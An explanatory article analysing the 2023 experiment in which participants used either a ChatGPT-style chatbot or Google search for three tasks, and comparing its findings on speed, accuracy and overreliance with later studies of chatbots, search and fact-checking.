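# The 2023 ChatGPT versus Google search experiment: speed, accuracy and overreliance on wrong answers

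## How the experiment compared a chatbot with a search engine

*ChatGPT vs. Google* (Xu, Feng and Chen, 2023) reports an online experiment in which 95 people did the same three search tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either a chatbot like ChatGPT or a search engine like Google. The chatbot group finished faster and had a similar average score, but it did much worse at checking facts, where most of its members accepted a false statement as true.

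A search engine responds to a query with a ranked list of web pages. The user has to choose a page, find the relevant passage and decide whether to believe it. This takes effort, but the user also sees who published the page and what surrounds the passage, and may notice disagreements after opening more than one page. A chatbot like ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. The user types a question in ordinary language and gets one written answer, with nothing to compare it to unless the chatbot gives its sources.

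The 2023 paper's main criticism of the chatbot is that it may lead to overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), who ran a similar comparison with people researching products, also use the word for reliance on erroneous content. A high acceptance rate is not by itself evidence of overreliance. If a chatbot gets 95 of 100 questions right and a user accepts every answer, the acceptance rate is 100%, but only five of those acceptances are overreliance, and a user who rejected answers at random would do worse. To measure overreliance, an experimenter has to count how many people accepted the wrong answers.

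### The two tools

Xu and colleagues built a website for each group to use instead of ChatGPT or Google.com. This let them record queries, responses and clicks in a timestamped server log.

The chatbot sent each question to OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo model through the company's application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. It kept the last few turns of the conversation in memory, so participants could ask follow-up questions without starting over. The model had no web access, so every name, date and web address in its answers came from its training, and it could not open a page to confirm a date or test a link. This was a bigger limitation than its knowledge cutoff, which OpenAI's reference page, *GPT-3.5 Turbo*, lists as 1 September 2021. The cutoff probably did little harm, since two of the tasks concern events of 1963 and 2009, and the large flight-booking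 sites were well established by 2021.

The search tool used Google's *Custom Search JSON API*, a service that sends Google results to another program, and showed ten results a page. Participants could type a query, scan the list and click through to live web pages, much as on Google.com, but the results would not have been quite the same. Google warns that a custom engine of this kind, even one that covers the whole web, searches only a subset of the main index. It also lacks real-time results, personalization and "Oneboxes", the special boxes that can show an answer directly on the results page. Ordinary Google often answers a simple factual question before the user clicks on anything, while the search group had to find the answer themselves. This tilts the comparison somewhat toward the chatbot, at least on easy facts, though it is hard to say by how much.

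The comparison is also hard to interpret because the tools differed in both the form and the source of their answers. The 2023 chatbot wrote a paragraph based on its training, without retrieving any web pages, while the search engine returned a list of links from the live web. If the two groups performed differently, the experiment alone cannot show which difference was responsible. A chatbot that wrote a single answer from freshly retrieved pages would have helped to separate the two, and such chatbots are now common. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI*, by Kirsten, Große Perdekamp and colleagues, compares Google's ordinary results with five systems from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity in which an LLM retrieves web pages and combines them into one response.

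Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment will soon need different tools. OpenAI classifies gpt-3.5-turbo as a legacy model and has recommended a replacement since July 2024. Google has closed its search interface to new customers and will discontinue it on 1 January 2027.

### The participants

Xu and colleagues recruited 112 English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They dropped everyone who failed the attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who are not reading carefully. Of the remaining 95 participants, 48 had used the chatbot and 47 the search tool. This was a between-subjects experiment, meaning it compared groups of people who each used only one tool, so the data cannot show how the same person would have done with the other one.

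Random assignment helps show whether the tool caused a difference in results, because the groups should be alike on average in everything else, even things nobody measured. Removing people afterwards can undo this. Seventeen of the 112 participants, about 15%, dropped out of the sample at this stage, and the tool they used may have influenced who they were. For example, searching might be tedious enough to make impatient people careless, so that they fail the attention checks, while the chatbot is quick enough that equally impatient people pass. The remaining search group would then be more patient on average and would look better at any task that rewards patience, whatever the merits of the tool. The final groups were similar in size, which is some reassurance that neither tool lost many more people than the other, if the original assignment was roughly even, but the groups could still contain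 different kinds of people.

Among the 95 remaining participants, the two groups showed no statistically significant difference in age, gender, education, employment, familiarity with the topics, experience with search engines, frequency of using them, self-rated search skill or experience with ChatGPT. A statistically significant difference is one larger than chance alone would often produce if there were no real difference. The search group reported somewhat more familiarity with the topics (4.09 against 3.56) and somewhat more experience with ChatGPT (3.32 against 2.83). Chance would produce a familiarity gap at least that large about one time in six, so that gap is no particular cause for concern.

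These checks are useful, but with fewer than 50 people in each group, they would normally miss differences smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. A more serious gap is that none of the nine characteristics measures patience or care, which attention checks select for and fact-checking requires.

After the tasks, participants rated 23 statements on a 7-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Most of the statements concerned the quality of the information, trust in the tool, and how easy, useful and enjoyable it was. Two served as a manipulation check, which tested whether participants noticed the intended difference between the tools. One was that the tool resembled a traditional search engine, and the other was that it had a conversational interface. The researchers reversed the scores for the first, so a high average across the two means that a participant saw the tool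 as conversational and unlike a search engine.

On the check of whether participants saw their tool as conversational, the chatbot group averaged 5.61 and the search group 4.64. The difference is statistically significant, but at about half a standard deviation it is small for two tools so unlike each other. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the search group leaned slightly toward describing a list of links as a conversational tool. The reason is unclear. Some people may have missed that the check's two statements pointed in opposite directions, or the stripped-down search page may have felt unfamiliar to people used to Google.com. This does not undermine the comparison of times and scores, because the tools behaved differently however participants described them. It does suggest some caution about the questionnaire answers, even though they came from people who had passed the attention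 checks.

### The tasks and their scoring

All participants did the same three tasks, and each task had a maximum score of 10:

- The space task asked who the first woman in space was and how old she was when she flew. The answers are Valentina Tereshkova and 26, worth 5 points each.
- The flight task asked for five websites, with links, for booking a flight from Phoenix to Cincinnati. Each correct answer earned 2 points.
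- The summit task gave participants three statements about the 2009 United Nations climate conference in Copenhagen and asked them to check each one and provide evidence. Each correct check earned 10/3 points, or about 3.33.

All of these tasks have answers that a grader can mark right or wrong, mostly without personal judgment. The exception is the flight task, because people can disagree about what counts as a correct link. Under the main rule, a link to the homepage of a booking site counted as correct. Xu and colleagues also scored the answers under a stricter rule that required the link to lead to flights between the two cities, and the choice of rule affects the results.

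In the summit task, participants have to check whether statements are correct, one of which contains a false date, whereas in the space and flight tasks they look for the answer to a question. Someone can be good at finding answers and still miss an error in a sentence that sounds right.

The overall score is the average of the three task scores, so listing five booking sites counts as much as checking three claims about a diplomatic conference. A participant who gets one of those claims wrong loses 3.33 points on that task but only 1.11 overall. Equal weights are simple, and no other set is obviously better, but a different mix of tasks could have produced a different overall winner with the same tools and participants.

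Participants worked under two rules, both of which affect what a wrong answer means. The first prohibited any tool other than the assigned one. This kept the groups distinct, because chatbot users couldn't also consult Google, but it restricted the two groups unequally. Search users who doubted a page could check one from a different publisher, while chatbot users who doubted an answer could only rephrase or repeat the question to the same model. Outside an experiment, most people could check the chatbot's answer against another source.

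The second rule told participants not to answer from their own knowledge. Without it, someone who already knew about Tereshkova could have scored full marks regardless of how well the tool worked. But the rule also discouraged participants from checking an answer against what they remembered, as people often do. A participant who vaguely recalled that the Copenhagen conference ended on another date would have had to ignore that memory to follow the rule. Participants who accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot may therefore have trusted it too much, or they may partly have been following instructions.

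It is also uncertain how well participants followed these instructions. They worked online, and a server log of activity inside the tool would miss a search in another browser window.

### Two ways of measuring time

Xu and colleagues asked participants to report how long each task took, and used the server logs to calculate how long each participant spent on the tool.

The self-reported times cover the whole task, including reading the results and writing down answers. This total is what most users would care about. But it depends on participants tracking time accurately and reporting it honestly. They may round their figures, and a pleasant task may seem shorter than a dull one, which could favor whichever tool they enjoyed more.

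The server logs avoid this problem but miss part of the work. For the chatbot, the logged time ran from the participant's first question to the last response. For the search tool, it ran from the first query to the last click on a result, or to the last query if no click followed. Neither measure includes what the participant did afterwards, such as reading the final response or page, refining the answer and writing it down. The researchers acknowledge that the logs probably understate the true time for this reason.

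The logs probably understate the time spent by different amounts for the two tools. In an invented example, a chatbot user asks one question, waits five seconds for the answer and reads it for a minute, and the log shows five seconds. A search user enters one query, looks over the results for twenty seconds, reads a page for a minute, then returns to the results and clicks on a second page. The log shows at least eighty seconds, because the first page's reading time falls between two recorded events. This difference follows from how the logged times are defined. The more tasks people finish with a single question, the more of the chatbot group's reading time the logs miss. The logs are good evidence of how long people interacted with each tool, but the self-reports are probably a better guide to how much time the chatbot saved on the whole task. The agreement between the logs and the self-reports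 on which group was faster is stronger evidence than either figure alone.

### Versions of the paper

The paper first appeared in July 2023 as a preprint, a version released before journal review. Feng lists presentations that year at a conference in Hong Kong in July, a workshop in San Francisco in September and an information-systems conference in Phoenix in October. The latest revision on SSRN, an online repository for working papers, is dated 11 December 2023.

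The July version describes the single experiment with 95 participants. In the December abstract, Xu and colleagues report two randomized experiments and extend the question to people who had both tools available. They keep the main findings on time, average performance and fact-checking, but leave out the July abstract's warning that ChatGPT may lead to overreliance and its finding that the chatbot evened out performance between people with different levels of education. They attribute the trouble with fact-checking to tasks that require extensive exploration to resolve conflicting information.

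No journal version seems to have appeared. In April 2024 Feng's CV still listed the paper as work in progress, planned for submission to *Management Science*. *Research*, the publication list on Xu's personal website, included no journal version as of March 2026. It did include *Paradigm Shift in Search*, a working paper under review on how generative AI changes search performance and behavior. This may well be the successor to the 2023 study, although Xu does not identify it as such. The HKU Business School profile page *Hailiang Chen* also omitted the study as of November 2026, but it lists only selected publications.

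## Why chatbot users finished faster with a similar average score

By their own timing, members of the chatbot group took an average of 11.35 minutes to do the three tasks, and members of the search group took 18.75. The server logs give 5.79 and 14.95 minutes. Xu and colleagues found a statistically significant gap on every task under both measures. The average times, in minutes, were:

| Task | Chatbot, self-report | Search, self-report | Chatbot, log | Search, log |
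|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 1.83 | 3.37 | 0.34 | 2.42 |
| Flight | 2.40 | 3.61 | 0.52 | 2.78 |
| Summit | 7.12 | 11.78 | 4.93 | 9.81 |
| All three | 11.35 | 18.75 | 5.79 | 14.95 |

The 95% confidence interval for the self-reported time saving, calculated from the published table, is about 4.6 to 10.2 minutes. This is the range of true savings reasonably compatible with the data. The chatbot almost certainly saved people time on these tasks, but the amount is quite uncertain.

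### One dataset, several headlines

Xu and colleagues emphasize the self-reported times, by which the search group took 65% longer. In *Search vs. AI*, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen (2023) used the logs and calculated a productivity gain of 158%, the largest in any study of AI he had analyzed. Both percentages are calculated correctly from data on the same 95 people. Equivalently, the chatbot group took 39% less time by the self-reports, or 61% less by the logs.

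Nielsen's calculation treats the logged time as the total time, but the logs leave out the time spent reading the last response and writing down an answer. At the logged 5.79 minutes per set of three tasks, a chatbot user could complete 10.4 sets an hour, compared with 4.0 for a search user. The self-reported times give 5.3 and 3.2 sets an hour.

The logs leave out more of the chatbot group's work than the search group's. Self-reported time exceeded logged time by 5.56 minutes in the chatbot group and 3.80 minutes in the search group. Nearly all of this difference comes from the space and flight tasks, where chatbot users often needed just one question. On the space task, their logged time was about 20 seconds, but they reported nearly two minutes. Xu and colleagues asked participants to use a timer, so the self-reports should be more accurate than guesses from memory. The fairest summary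 is probably that chatbot users saved about seven minutes, or 40%.

### Where the saving came from

The chatbot group saved little of this time by asking fewer questions. Its members sent an average of 7.36 queries, compared with 8.13 in the search group, and that difference could easily be due to chance. By self-report, the chatbot group spent about 93 seconds per query and the search group 138. At the search group's pace, 7.36 queries would have taken 17 minutes, so sending fewer queries accounts for less than two of the seven minutes saved, and the rest comes from spending less time per query.

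According to Xu and colleagues, chatbot users finished faster mainly because they did not have to find good keywords by trial and error and had less to read, since the chatbot summarized the information for them. This seems right, although the researchers do not report how many pages the search group opened, which would have been the most direct evidence.

Chatbot users also wrote longer queries, averaging 37.5 against 12.1. Xu and colleagues do not state the unit, but it must be words, since 12 characters would barely fit "first woman". The gap varied widely between tasks. Queries were fairly similar in length on the space task (13.5 words against 9.9), but on the summit task the chatbot group averaged 81 words per query and the search group 20. The three statements that participants had to check total only about 85 words, so many chatbot users probably pasted in whole statements, or several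 at once. Pasting takes a few seconds, while a search user usually has to pick out keywords and may have to do so again if the results are poor. In the product-research experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people using an LLM also finished faster with more complex queries, but there they sent fewer queries too.

The summit task accounted for 4.66 of the 7.40 minutes saved, or about 63%. This weakens the claim that the chatbot made people more productive, because the chatbot group did much worse on that task. If people finished sooner partly because they accepted a false statement without checking it, some of the time saved came from skipping checks. The other 2.74 minutes are better evidence of a gain in efficiency. On the space and flight tasks together, the chatbot group took 4.23 minutes, compared with 6.98 for the search group, and scored at least as well under the main scoring rule.

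### The space and flight tasks

Everyone in the chatbot group got full marks for naming Valentina Tereshkova and giving her age. The search group averaged 8.19 out of 10. The name and the age were worth five points each, so the 47 searchers got 17 of 94 items wrong. Between nine and 17 people made those mistakes, which means at least 30 searchers got both items right.

Google's first result contained the correct answer, but the page mentioned several names and participants often picked the wrong one. Nielsen adds that many American websites describe the first American woman in space, which makes the question a little harder than it looks. On ordinary Google, an answer box at the top of the results might have kept some participants from choosing the wrong name.

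The 48 perfect scores on this task are weaker evidence than they appear for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that ChatGPT is highly effective at retrieving facts. All 48 people asked the same model much the same question about a famous event, so their scores are close to one correct answer counted 48 times. If the model had been wrong about Tereshkova's age, most of the group would probably have been wrong too. The task does show that a chatbot with the right answer can spare people a reading error, but one question isn't enough to tell how often the chatbot is right.

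On the flight task, the chatbot group scored 9.81 and the search group 9.74 when a booking site's homepage counted as a correct link. Most of the chatbot group's links were homepages, while the search group's tended to lead straight to flights from Phoenix to Cincinnati. When Xu and colleagues counted only direct links as correct, the search group scored 8.88 and the chatbot group 5.00.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to the specific keywords that people type into Google. The chatbot's lack of web access probably mattered too. It could easily reproduce the address of a well-known travel site from its training, but it could not look up the site's page for a particular route.

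Which rule is fairer is debatable. A homepage fits the instructions, which asked for websites "that can be used for booking a flight" between the two cities. But a homepage leaves more to do for someone who wants to fly, and doing it on five sites could use up the 1.2 minutes that the chatbot saved on this task.

The average of 5.00 is a little odd. If homepages received no marks under the stricter rule and most of the chatbot group's links were homepages, the average should have been below 5. Xu and colleagues may have given homepages half marks, in which case a harsher rule would have widened the gap further.

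### How the average came out similar

The overall scores were 8.55 for the chatbot group and 8.77 for the search group. The chatbot group scored 1.81 points higher on the space task and 0.07 higher on the flight task, but 2.54 lower on the summit task, which left it 0.22 points behind on average across the three tasks.

Xu and colleagues describe this as the same level of performance because the difference is not statistically significant. This does not prove that the groups performed equally, but readers can use the published table to estimate roughly how large the true difference could be. The researchers report an F-statistic of 0.83, which compares the variation between the groups with the variation within them. With two groups, the square root of F, 0.91, is the size of the difference divided by its standard error, so the standard error is about 0.22 / 0.91 = 0.24. Multiplying this by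 1.99, the usual factor for samples of this size, gives a margin of 0.48 and a 95% confidence interval of about -0.70 to +0.26.

The data are compatible with the chatbot group doing slightly better overall or doing worse by 0.7 points out of 10. An average loss of 0.7 is equivalent to losing 2.1 points on one of the three tasks. The data rule out a large overall difference in either direction on these tasks, but they don't show that the tools are equally good.

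The confidence interval also takes the tasks and the scoring as given, and the result is sensitive to both. These averages, again calculated from the published table, show what happens under other choices:

| Tasks and scoring | Chatbot group | Search group |
|---|---|---|
| All three, homepages accepted | 8.55 | 8.77 |
| All three, links must show the route | 6.94 | 8.48 |
| Space and flight only, homepages accepted | 9.91 | 8.97 |
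| Flight and summit only, homepages accepted | 7.82 | 9.06 |

With the stricter rule for links, the search group leads by 1.54 points. Even under the least favorable assumption about how scores on the three tasks were related, that gap is at least 3.8 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Without the summit task, the chatbot group leads by almost a point, and without the space task, it trails by more than a point.

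The average scores were similar for one mix of tasks under one scoring rule. There is no reason to expect the same result for someone who mostly looks up simple facts or mostly checks claims, so the scores for each task are much more informative.

### Did the chatbot level out differences in education?

Xu and colleagues also report that ChatGPT evened out performance across education levels. On the space task, chatbot users did equally well whatever their education. Among search users, people with doctorates did about as well as the chatbot group, and everyone else did worse. The researchers liken this to an experiment on professional writing in which ChatGPT helped weaker workers most. Nielsen repeats the point under the heading of AI as an "egalitarian catalyst".

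The space task can't show much about whether more educated people were better at using the chatbot, because everyone in the chatbot group got full marks. A harder set of questions, including some that the chatbot answered badly at first, would have been a better test, because people could then have differed in how they rephrased questions or noticed mistakes.

The flight task showed no clear differences by education with either tool. On the summit task, better-educated search users scored higher than less-educated ones, while education made no difference to the chatbot group's scores. Summit scores had room to differ by education, so this is better evidence that education mattered less with the chatbot. The chatbot may have made people more equal on this task, but only in the sense that a degree no longer helped. The chatbot group scored lower than the search group at every education level,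 including the lowest.

The numbers are also very small. The researchers sorted people into five education levels, from no college to a doctorate, so each group averaged fewer than ten people per level and probably had far fewer with doctorates. They chart the pattern but do not report a test of whether education mattered more in one group than in the other. The study gives only weak support for the leveling effect, though the idea is reasonable to investigate in a larger study.

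### What users thought of the tools

On the 7-point scale, the chatbot group gave higher ratings for usefulness (6.19 against 5.30), enjoyment (5.87 against 4.74) and satisfaction (6.06 against 5.27). These differences are fairly large, about 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations. The gap in ease of use was smaller (6.00 against 5.57) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Xu and colleagues suggest this was because people were already used to Google and the tasks were not very hard. Nielsen finds it remarkable that Google did not score higher on ease of use, given people's years of practice with it.

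The usefulness rating partly measures speed, since one of its three statements was that the tool let the participant finish quickly. None of the ratings measures accuracy. Participants filled in the questionnaire before the researchers had marked their answers, so they were judging how the search had felt. Most of the chatbot group had just accepted a false statement, yet on average the group was very satisfied and rated the quality of the information higher than the Google group did. Satisfaction therefore seems a poor guide to whether a search went well.

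In 2023, novelty may have raised the chatbot's ratings too, but a later experiment also found a preference for ChatGPT among people who reported a lot of experience with generative AI. *From Search to Dialogue*, a paper by Schätzle, Walenta and colleagues for the 2026 Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, describes how 120 people recruited in 2025 studied two unfamiliar topics, the Omo River in Ethiopia and the okapi, a relative of the giraffe. Each person used ChatGPT for one topic and Google for the other, in random order, and took a 15-question quiz on each. On average, they rated the user experience at 5.10 for ChatGPT and 4.47 for Google, and their satisfaction with the learning at 5.88 and 5.47. These gaps, about 0.5 and 0.4 standard deviations, are somewhat smaller than in 2023, although the questions and tasks were different.

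Schätzle and colleagues write that ChatGPT significantly improved learning success, but using ChatGPT had almost no correlation with the number of correct answers (-0.049). Their argument is indirect. People who used ChatGPT enjoyed the experience more, people who enjoyed it more answered "I do not know" less often, and people who gave that answer less often got more questions right. Each link may hold without ChatGPT having helped anyone learn, for instance if people who learn easily also enjoy the process more. Using ChatGPT also had almost no correlation with the number of "I do not know" answers (0.039).

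Schätzle and colleagues required participants to spend at least five minutes with each tool, so their experiment can't test whether ChatGPT is faster. It does suggest that people who spend a fixed minimum of time on a topic remember about as much with either tool.

### Larger samples and other tasks

In a much larger experiment, *A New Era of Online Search?*, Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,526 people from a representative US sample to ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT users were again faster and, unlike in the 2023 experiment, were also more likely to find the correct solution.

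Most of the team works at the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions (NIM), whose *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making* describes what appears to be the same experiment, with a final sample of 1,503. In NIM's account, participants had to pick the best of three smartphones or three theme parks according to set criteria. They could visit other websites whichever tool they started with. For theme parks, where the relevant information was harder to find, 59% of ChatGPT users chose correctly, compared with 39% of Google users.

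That is a big difference, and with a sample of this size it is unlikely to be a fluke. But guessing among three options would be right 33% of the time, so the Google users did barely better than chance, and four in ten ChatGPT users still chose the wrong park. The task also suits a chatbot, because comparing three parks on several criteria means combining facts from different pages, which an LLM does in a single response. The 2023 experiment tested only the chatbot's ability to summarize a page or two.

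NIM also reports that 73% of Google users visited other websites, compared with 12% of ChatGPT users. This supports the view that chatbots save time mainly because users have less to read. Visiting fewer websites is not by itself a sign of overreliance, since the people who read less were right more often.

Despite the better results, Kaiser and colleagues' participants said they preferred Google. NIM attributes this to habit and trust in traditional search engines. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the high satisfaction ratings in the 2023 experiment, because people can be pleased with a tool they have just used and still intend to return to their usual one. But it makes those ratings weak evidence about which tool people would choose.

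The 2023 pattern also seems to hold when the chatbot can search the web. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which people used both Bing Chat and Bing Search across 24 tasks. They did equally well with both, but with Bing Chat they spent less time, clicked less, were more satisfied and felt more successful. Bing Chat combines an LLM with web search, so much of the time saving probably comes from getting a written answer, whether or not that answer is based on training alone.

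Whether a chatbot saves time depends on the task. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), participants looked for a live event they would like to attend. Using only a conversational interface made them search longer, feel less satisfied and place a lower dollar value on their choice. Some participants kept asking the LLM for more suggestions for a long time. A chatbot user can stop after getting the answer to the question about the first woman in space, but choosing an event has no such stopping point, and a list of links lets people look over many options at once.

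## Why chatbot users did worse at fact-checking

On the summit task, the chatbot group averaged 5.83 out of 10 and the search group 8.37. Each of the three statements was worth a third of the marks, so these averages correspond to 84 correct checks out of 144 for the chatbot group and 118 out of 141 for the search group. More than half of the chatbot group's mistakes came from one false date, and Xu and colleagues report enough detail to trace most of that error's path from the model to the participants' answers.

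### One false date

According to the first statement, the Copenhagen conference ran from 7 to 15 December 2009. It actually ended on 18 December. When Xu and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether the statement was true or false, it answered that it was true and repeated the wrong dates. It gave the correct dates when they asked when the conference took place.

The model could therefore produce the correct dates, but it didn't use them to check a sentence that contained different ones. A search engine is less prone to this problem because a query with the wrong date still brings up pages about the conference, and the query doesn't change what those pages say. The task also encouraged chatbot users to ask the weaker form of question, since they could paste in the statements they were given, as many probably did.

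Prompt wording affected early versions of ChatGPT in other ways too. *Good evidence confuses ChatGPT when used for health information*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a test in which accuracy on health questions fell to 63% when the prompt included evidence. Accuracy fell whether the evidence was correct or not, so a tendency to agree with the user can't be the whole explanation.

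In the chatbot group, 34 of the 48 participants (70.8%) wrongly marked the first statement "True". This statement therefore accounts for at least 34 of the group's 60 mistakes on the task.

ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers about the third statement, which concerned criticism of the United States for proposing to cut emissions by only 6% from 1990 levels. When Xu and colleagues entered the same prompt several times, the model sometimes identified the statement as incorrect, but even then it didn't give the right percentage. Two participants could have pasted in the same sentence and received opposite answers, so some of the differences in their scores may have been due to luck.

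### Were the users careless?

Xu and colleagues write that chatbot users often showed "a lack of diligence" and were less motivated to verify the chatbot's answers. They cite the 70.8% figure as evidence of overreliance. The figure is suggestive, but it leaves out several details readers need.

The researchers could have used the server log to count how many of the 34 people received a wrong answer from the model, but they report only their own trials. Most of the 34 probably did see a wrong answer. Anyone who saw the correct dates and still marked the statement "True" misread the answer, which is a different problem from relying on a wrong one.

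The paper also gives no matching figure for the search group, but the group's published average allows a rough estimate. A score of 8.37 out of 10 is about 2.51 correct statements out of three, or 23 mistakes among 47 people. Even if every mistake concerned the date, at most 49% of the search group accepted it. The real rate was probably lower, since some mistakes must have been on the harder emissions statement. This assumes that nobody received partial marks, which fits the data because both groups' averages correspond to whole numbers of correct answers.

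The chatbot group accepted the false date more often, by at least 22 percentage points. Even this minimum gap is statistically significant, though only just, so the chatbot very likely made a difference. It is harder to say whether it did so by making people careless.

Chatbot users don't seem to have been especially careless. On the summit task, they sent an average of 4.51 queries, compared with 4.35 for search users, a difference well within chance. They also reported spending more than seven minutes on it, longer than on the other two tasks combined. Few of them can have pasted in all three statements once and moved on, though some of their queries may have been requests for the evidence the task required rather than checks on the chatbot's verdicts.

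It is also unclear what a diligent chatbot user should have done. Participants could not use other tools, so they could only ask again, and asking in the same form might have produced the same error. Asking when the conference took place worked in the researchers' own trial, but a participant had little reason to try this without already knowing that the model handled the two questions differently.

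Xu and colleagues also observe that participants tended to accept what they found with either tool without questioning the sources. If both groups were equally uncritical, diligence can't explain why their scores differed. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT gave many of its users the wrong date, while many people using search found a page with the correct one.

In the abstract of their December 2023 revision, Xu and colleagues put more weight on users' trust in the results, reporting that strong confidence in their accuracy can make ChatGPT less effective. They also report that people with access to both tools had outcomes between those of people with only ChatGPT and people with only Google. This suggests that adding Google recovers only part of the loss on fact-checking, but the abstract doesn't break the result down by task. Its explanation, that ChatGPT performs poorly when users have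 to resolve conflicting information, may fit the emissions figure, but users could have settled the date with one differently worded question.

### What the ratings measured

Chatbot users reported about the same level of trust as search users, averaging 5.38 and 5.30 respectively on the 7-point scale. One might expect a larger difference if chatbot users believed the model too readily.

The questionnaire was poorly suited to detecting excessive trust, though. Two of its four trust statements were about whether participants relied fully on the tool's answers and counted on the tool during the tasks, which the experiment's rules said everyone was supposed to do. Only the other two were about whether the answers seemed reliable. Similar trust in the two tools is also a problem in itself, because the chatbot gave more wrong answers on this task and so deserved less trust.

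Participants rated the chatbot's information quality higher than Google search's, 5.90 to 4.62. This is better evidence that the chatbot's answers were tidy than that participants thought they were more accurate, because none of the three statements behind the rating mentions accuracy. The statements covered whether the participant saw a lot of useless information, whether there was too much information, and whether what they wanted seemed to be unavailable. A page of ten links will usually contain more irrelevant material than a written paragraph, even if the paragraph is wrong.

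Another comparison from the GPT-3.5 period did find a difference in trust. University College Dublin describes a study in which participants in Ireland and India used either ChatGPT or Google to find out about LGBTQIA+ elected representatives in their own countries. Google users were more accurate on every question. ChatGPT invented politicians and mislabeled the sexuality of real ones, yet people were more likely to trust its information. The model was unusually bad on this subject, so the result is weak evidence of its average accuracy, but it suggests that the similar trust ratings for the two tools in Xu and colleagues' experiment may not generalize.

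### Separating right answers from wrong ones

The 70.8% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what each person was told. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, avoided this problem by fixing the AI's answers in advance. They recruited 80 people through Prolific, assigned 16 to each of five conditions, and asked each person to judge 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a dataset of statements that people had written, using Wikipedia, to fool others.

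One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, as a stand-in for search results, and a third saw a short ChatGPT explanation of whether each claim was true. The experiment used the other two groups to test possible remedies for overreliance. One saw two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The last group saw the Wikipedia paragraphs and a single ChatGPT explanation, like the third group's.

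The model was gpt-3.5-turbo, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment, but here it based its explanations on the retrieved paragraphs. This raised its accuracy on the claims from 59.5% to 78%.

Overall, people who read explanations judged 74% of claims correctly, compared with 73% for people who read the paragraphs and 59% for people with no help. They were also much faster, at 1.01 minutes per claim against 2.53 with the paragraphs. This is close to the pattern of the 2023 search experiment, with a large saving in time and a similar average. The average again hid a large difference, which appeared when Si and colleagues sorted the claims by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation had reached the right verdict:

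| What participants saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People shown a wrong explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no help. This is much stronger evidence of overreliance than the Copenhagen date, because the researchers knew which explanations were wrong and had comparison groups for the same kinds of claims. An acceptance rate on its own exaggerates the harm, because many people would have reached the wrong verdict without the explanation. Wrong explanations added about 14 percentage points of error compared with no help, or 19 compared with the paragraphs. These numbers are rough because there were only 16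 people per condition and about four wrong explanations per person. The 35% figure has a margin of around 12 points either way.

Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they apparently saw no reason to think longer about the wrong ones. They often said that the explanation looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT. Those who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT labeled a claim about where the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried as false, then gave details that supported it. ChatGPT's answer about the Copenhagen conference had no such contradiction, since its verdict matched the dates it gave.

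Both remedies had drawbacks. The opposing explanations raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where the ordinary explanation was right. ChatGPT could write a persuasive case for a false claim, and readers then had to choose between two confidently worded explanations. Showing the retrieved paragraphs alongside the ordinary explanation kept accuracy at 87% when the explanation was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was 43%, which is not a statistically significant improvement on 35%. Readers also took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they no longer saved time. The results support a significant reduction in overreliance only for the opposing explanations, although Si and colleagues report one for both remedies in their introduction.

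The table also gives a rough idea of how accurate an AI has to be before its explanations help more than they hurt. Compared with the paragraphs, an explanation raised accuracy by 8 points when it was right and lowered it by 19 when it was wrong. These effects cancel out if the AI is right about 70% of the time. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so the averages were nearly equal. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 97% of the time, its explanations would raise average accuracy by about 7 points over the paragraphs, even though people would still accept most of its few mistakes.

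That calculation assumes the explanations affected only the claims they were about. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports a preregistered, randomized experiment on another possible harm, which is that fact checks by ChatGPT 3.5 could make people worse at telling true political headlines from false ones.

### How current models check claims

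The errors in these experiments came from a 2023 model, and an LLM with web access is now much more likely to catch a false date. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on 225 facts that had changed after their training, such as who runs a company or which club a footballer plays for. In one part of the test, models judged claims that contained either the current fact or the outdated one. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, judged 432 of 443 claims (97.5%) correctly with its ordinary web search. Without search, its accuracy was 55.7%, barely better than guessing.

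These percentages leave out cases where the model answered that it couldn't verify the claim. Most prompts also required a fixed answer line, and in a separate check without search, requiring this line reduced Luna's endorsement of false claims by 17.5 points compared with free prose. People may therefore see more errors in ordinary conversation than in the test.

Even so, Luna showed no sign of the specific weakness that misled the 2023 chatbot group. It scored 93.5% on open questions and slightly higher on judging claims about the same kinds of facts. When Walters and colleagues gave several models the same saved search results, accuracy on claims was lower and more varied, from 77% to 94%. Google's Gemma 4 31B, for example, scored 77% on claims and 92% on open questions, so some smaller models may still have trouble judging a claim that a user presents. For facts that hadn't changed, the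 closer parallel to a conference in 2009, every model answered at least 97% of questions correctly with search.

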